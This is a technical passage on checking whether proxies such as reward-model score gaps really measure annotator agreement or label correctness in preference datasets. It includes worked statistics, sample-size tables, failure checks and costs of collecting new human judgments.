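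A visible difference between answers can be easy to learn even when people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose one set of pairs contrasts correct answers with wrong ones, and annotators are unanimous. Another contrasts long answers with short ones, and 60% of annotators prefer the long answer. If the majority decides the labels, a model can learn a simple, consistent rule from either set. Both sets could also raise a benchmark score if the judge favors long answers. The training results might therefore look the same, even though annotators agreed much less on the second set. This could plausibly happen in practice, because reward models produced score gaps about as large for pairs with diverging preferences as for pairs on which people agreed.

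The same caution applies to small gaps. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues compared their gaps with votes or repeated choices, so the first study's gains don't show that annotators were sure about difficult pairs, and the second's don't show that they were unsure. In Wibisono and colleagues' experiments, larger gaps produced better models even though an oracle defined the gaps, so they didn't depend on how sure any annotator was.

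## Checking a proxy on your own data

Training results can't show whether a proxy measures certainty, so a team that needs to know has to collect new human judgments. It sorts the dataset by the proxy, samples pairs from the whole range, has several people judge each pair, and checks whether they agree more often on pairs the proxy rates as more certain. A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a useful relationship, but not a weak one.

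### Choosing what to measure

The judgments have to match the intended use, because a proxy can predict one kind of certainty and not another.

| Intended use | Kind of certainty | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing wrong labels | Label correctness | A careful check by someone able to find the errors |
| Finding pairs that divide people | Annotator agreement | Choices from several new annotators |
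| Setting target margins | Preference strength | Strength ratings from several annotators |
| Finding arbitrary choices | Repeatability | A second choice from the same annotator some days later |

A team can easily check repeatability in any test by showing some annotators a few pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items, although they don't know how small a set can be and still help. In one dataset they examined, an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They found such inconsistencies even among people who passed attention checks, and annotators' demographic and psychological traits were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent. A team therefore can't rely on screening annotators to avoid the problem.

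In the worked example below, a team has 10,000 pairs with reward-model scores and wants to know whether small absolute score gaps identify the pairs people disagree on.

### Collecting the judgments

The team sorts the pairs by absolute gap, divides them into ten equal groups and draws 33 at random from each, so that the 330 pairs represent the whole dataset. Sampling only the two ends would overstate how well the proxy works in the middle, where a cut-off may well fall.

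Five new annotators judge each pair without seeing the original label or the scores, with the two responses in random order. One extra vote wouldn't be enough. De Langis, Walker and colleagues collected three new judgments on each of 1,000 pairs from HH for *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), and these matched the original label only 59% of the time. Their annotators also tended to skip words near the end of a response, especially if they went on to reject it. If the responses are long, a question about the last paragraph can encourage annotators to finish reading.

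Annotators need a tie option and at least two degrees of preference. Chittepu and colleagues note that people rate preference strength inconsistently, so it is safer to compare each annotator's strong preferences with the same annotator's weak ones.

With five judgments, the team can sort the pairs like this:

- A pair is split if at least two annotators prefer each response.
- It is agreed if at least three prefer one response and no more than one prefers the other.
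- Otherwise too few annotators had a preference, and the pair counts as a tie.

With only five votes per pair, some pairs will land in the wrong group. If nobody calls a tie, a pair that divides the population evenly will look agreed 37.5% of the time, and one on which 80% of people prefer the same response will look split 26% of the time. These errors pull the AUROC toward 0.5. If a fifth of the pairs in each group belong in the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to the proxy, a true AUROC of 0.65 becomes 0.5 + 0.15 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.59. More votes per pair would reduce this distortion, but on a fixed budget you could label fewer pairs.

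### Reading the results

Suppose 30 of the 330 pairs are ties, 150 are split and 150 are agreed. The team sets the ties aside and sorts the other 300 pairs into ten groups of 30, from the smallest gaps to the largest.

| Decile of absolute gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split pairs | 16 | 17 | 17 | 15 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Agreed pairs | 14 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 18 |

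**Agreement by decile** shows how agreement varies with the proxy. It rises from 47% in the lowest decile to 60% in the highest, but with 30 pairs per decile, each percentage has a standard error of about 9 points, so the rise could easily be chance. With real data, the table might also show that only the lowest decile differs from the rest. The proxy could then identify a few doubtful pairs but couldn't rank the others.

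The deciles should use the percentage of agreed pairs, as here, rather than the average size of the majority. Five coin flips always produce a majority, which averages 69% of the flips, so pairs without any agreement can appear to have substantial agreement.

A team looking for wrong labels can use the same table with signed gaps to see where new annotators stop agreeing with the label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues treated the 10% of pairs with the lowest mean gaps as mostly mislabelled and reversed their labels. With other data and another scorer, most labels in the lowest decile might be right. New judgments on 33 pairs from that decile would give a rough check.

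**The AUROC** condenses the ranking into one number. Using small gaps to predict split pairs gives 0.55 here. For a useless proxy tested on m split and n agreed pairs, the standard error is

√( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) )

With 150 pairs in each group, the standard error is √(301 / 270,000), or about 0.033. A measured 0.55 then has a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.62, so it doesn't show that the proxy works. A proxy with no relation to agreement would do at least this well about 7% of the time. Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If only 33 of the 300 pairs were split, the standard error would be 0.053.

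**Calibration** compares the fitted probability with the votes. Suppose that, for the 60 pairs with the largest gaps, the average probability is 84%, but annotators chose the higher-scoring response in only 70% of the votes that weren't ties. The standard error should be based on 60 pairs, not 300 votes, because votes on the same pair tend to agree. If the share of votes for the higher-scoring response has a standard deviation of 30 points across pairs, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 14-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The team may have fitted the temperature on majority votes, because if each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing a response, a majority of five will choose it about 84% of the time.

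Refitting on individual votes and checking the fit on held-out pairs would correct the average probability but not the ranking of pairs. Because the AUROC is so close to 0.5, the corrected probabilities would be nearly the same for every pair.

### How many pairs would settle it

The number depends on how good the proxy really is. These are the sample sizes that give an 80% chance of a result clearly different from 0.5, if half the pairs are split:

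| True AUROC | Pairs needed, without ties |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | About 1,050 |
| 0.60 | About 260 |
| 0.65 | About 120 |

Around 510 pairs would be enough to make a measured AUROC of 0.55 statistically significant. But measurements vary, so a proxy whose true AUROC is 0.55 would fall short of significance in about half of all tests with 510 pairs.

It may not be worth finding out whether a proxy is slightly better than chance. Suppose the gaps for split pairs and for the other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and the team flags the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps. With an AUROC of 0.55, about 56% of the flagged pairs are split, compared with 50% for random choice. At 0.65, the figure is about 68%. The 300-pair test is good at detecting the larger benefit, and few teams would change their plans for the smaller one.

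### Signs that the proxy is failing

An overall AUROC can look good for the wrong reasons, or conceal a failure in part of the data.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The scorer shares the annotators' preference for long answers | The relationship disappears among pairs of similar length |
| The scorer is confidently wrong in one domain | Large negative gaps cluster there |
| One source fills the top of the ranking | Its share of the top decile is far above its share of the dataset |
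| The analysis counts ties as disagreement | Many "split" pairs with small gaps have mostly tie votes |

To check for a shared length bias, the team repeats the analysis on pairs whose responses differ in length by, say, less than 10%. This check requires many pairs. If the AUROC is 0.65 overall but 0.54 among 60 pairs of similar length, the drop may be due to chance, because the standard error for those 60 pairs is 0.075. About 250 such pairs would reduce it to 0.037.

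When large negative gaps cluster in one domain, checking a sample shows whether the scorer or the labels are wrong. Suppose code makes up 15% of the dataset but half of the pairs with gaps below −3. The team can run the code in 20 of those pairs. If the labels are right, the team shouldn't rely on the scorer for code. If they are wrong, the gaps have exposed a batch of bad labels.

When most of the top-ranked examples come from one source, the AUROC may reflect a difference between sources. A dataset of easy questions could have both larger gaps and higher agreement than a dataset of hard ones, even if the gap doesn't predict agreement within either dataset. Calculating the AUROC separately for each source shows whether this is happening. If it is, the earlier repairs for mixed rankings apply.

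The handling of ties can change the conclusion by itself. Suppose the gaps of the 30 tied pairs are spread evenly over the two lowest deciles. These are the results from the same judgments:

| Treatment of the 30 ties | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Set aside | 0.55 |
| Counted as split | 0.61 |
| Counted as agreed | 0.48 |

The 0.61 is more than three standard errors above chance, but a team could easily get it by mistake. A program that defines a split pair as one where neither response won four votes would count a unanimous tie as a disagreement. The team would then have strong evidence that small gaps predict ties, but might believe that they predict opposing preferences.

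### Why randomly flipped labels make a poor test

You can test a proxy by reversing some labels at random and checking whether it finds them. This is cheaper than collecting judgments, but it is a fair test only if real errors are equally likely on every pair. Researchers call errors instance-dependent when their probability varies with the example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) illustrates this with medical images that are hard to diagnose.

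In the earlier example, 10% of labels are wrong and the scorer is right 80% of the time. With 1,000 pairs and random errors, the gap will be negative for about 80 of the 100 wrong labels. If all the errors instead occurred where annotators chose a longer but worse answer, a reward model trained on similar labels might score only 30 of those 100 pairs correctly.

| | Random errors | Errors caused by length |
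|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels with a negative gap | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct labels with a negative gap | 180 of 900 | 130 of 900 |
| Share of negative gaps that reveal a wrong label | 31% | 19% |

The scorer's overall accuracy is 80% in both columns, but the random test makes it look almost three times as good at finding errors. The random test can also make the absolute gap look less useful than it is. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gap can't find random flips but may help with mistakes on close comparisons.

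A similar problem occurs with other kinds of data. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), methods that select clean examples can do considerably worse on instance-dependent errors than on evenly spread ones, because instance-dependent errors make correct and incorrect labels harder to tell apart.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, build this idea into DPO. They estimate a separate flipping probability ε for each pair from the responses' lengths, their likelihoods and their implicit rewards. If the model being trained gives the true preference a probability p, the probability of the recorded label is

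(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

For example, with p = 95% and ε = 30%, the predicted probability of seeing that label is only 68%, so a contrary label has less influence on training. When ε is above 50%, training reverses the label.

They tested the method by flipping labels in a simulated pattern based on the same features. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small model trained with ordinary DPO matched 51.9% of clean test labels, down from 68.2% without added flips. A method that assumes the same error rate for every pair fell from 70.1% to 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. The new method fell from 73.1% to 70.8%.

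The simulation is good evidence that methods designed for random errors can fail on errors with a pattern, but weaker evidence that the new method would find human errors. It flipped every pair whose flipping probability exceeded 80%, which makes errors unusually easy to predict from the features. Before adding the flips, the researchers had also removed pairs whose ratings differed by 0.5 or less, and people may well make the most mistakes on those comparisons. New judgments avoid both problems because the errors are real.

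### What the test costs

De Langis and colleagues paid participants $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or 30 cents per judgment before any platform fees. At that rate, these are the costs for the team with 10,000 pairs:

| Option | Judgments | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 330 pairs | 1,650 | $495 |
| Test with 1,050 pairs | 5,250 | $1,575 |
| Four extra votes on a tenth of the dataset | 4,000 | $1,200 |
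| Four extra votes on every pair | 40,000 | $12,000 |

The pairs averaged 356 words, including the prompt, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth. Using experts or longer texts would cost much more, but the relative costs of the options would be similar.

A team that hasn't started collecting labels can ask annotators to record preference strength, which takes one more click. These ratings are noisy, but nobody can recover them later. Collecting extra votes on a random tenth of the pairs takes more labeling, but it gives the team direct evidence of agreement, which it can use to test any proxy it thinks of afterwards. The team could also log how annotators read, though the signal seems weak. In de Langis and colleagues' data, annotators who disagreed took 338 milliseconds per word and those who agreed took 315.

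Teams should also keep a record of who labelled each pair, which costs nothing. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use this information to estimate how likely each label is to be right. They assume that every pair has one correct label and that each annotator records it with a certain probability η, the annotator's reliability. If the model being trained gives the label a probability p, the confidence in that label is

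w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

In the earlier six-pair example, the scorer gave pair C's label a probability of 18%. The confidence rises to 66% if the annotator's reliability is 90%, but only to 25% if it is 60%. The method uses w as a soft label, sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, and repeats both steps as the model trains.

On MultiPref, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%. It also helped on UltraFeedback prompts, where the researchers had no annotator identities and treated all the labels as one person's. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained 7.0 points there with a starting reliability of 0.9, but only 2.4 to 2.9 points with the other starting values. Training took about 11% longer on average across four kinds of loss.

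Some of the labels that RE-PO gave low confidence look wrong. For one prompt, the answer was supposed to be a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The chosen response gave the right number, then invented and answered a long series of further questions. The rejected response gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO gave that label a confidence of about 4%.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates of annotators' reliability converge on the true values if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could give wrong labels high confidence. If the model favours long answers, for instance, annotators who share that bias will seem more reliable than those who resist it. Like the earlier method for weighting votes, RE-PO gives low reliability to annotators with unusual but consistent tastes. RE-PO's confidence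 is therefore another proxy that a team should test against new judgments.

### Deciding what to do with the proxy

How accurate a proxy needs to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. Dropping a good pair loses data, and reversing a correct label adds an error, but sending a good pair back to annotators uses only a few extra votes. A proxy too weak for filtering can therefore still be worth using to choose which pairs to re-annotate.

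| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole AUROC interval is above the level the team needs, and the relationship holds within sources and among pairs of similar length | Use the proxy |
| The whole interval is above 0.5, but the proxy falls short of the other requirements | Use it only to choose pairs for re-annotation |
| The interval includes 0.5 | Drop it, or test more pairs if a small gain would matter |

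The team should choose the required level before seeing the results. For filtering, 0.60 is a reasonable minimum, though no research establishes it as a standard. The probabilities also need to match the votes if the team plans to use them as weights. If the team uses the proxy only to choose pairs for re-annotation, it should still spend some of the budget on randomly chosen pairs, because otherwise nobody will find the errors the proxy misses.

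Because the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.62, the team in the example should stop using the score gap to look for disagreement. The signed gap might still help it find wrong labels, but the team would need a separate test, with experts checking the answers, to find out.
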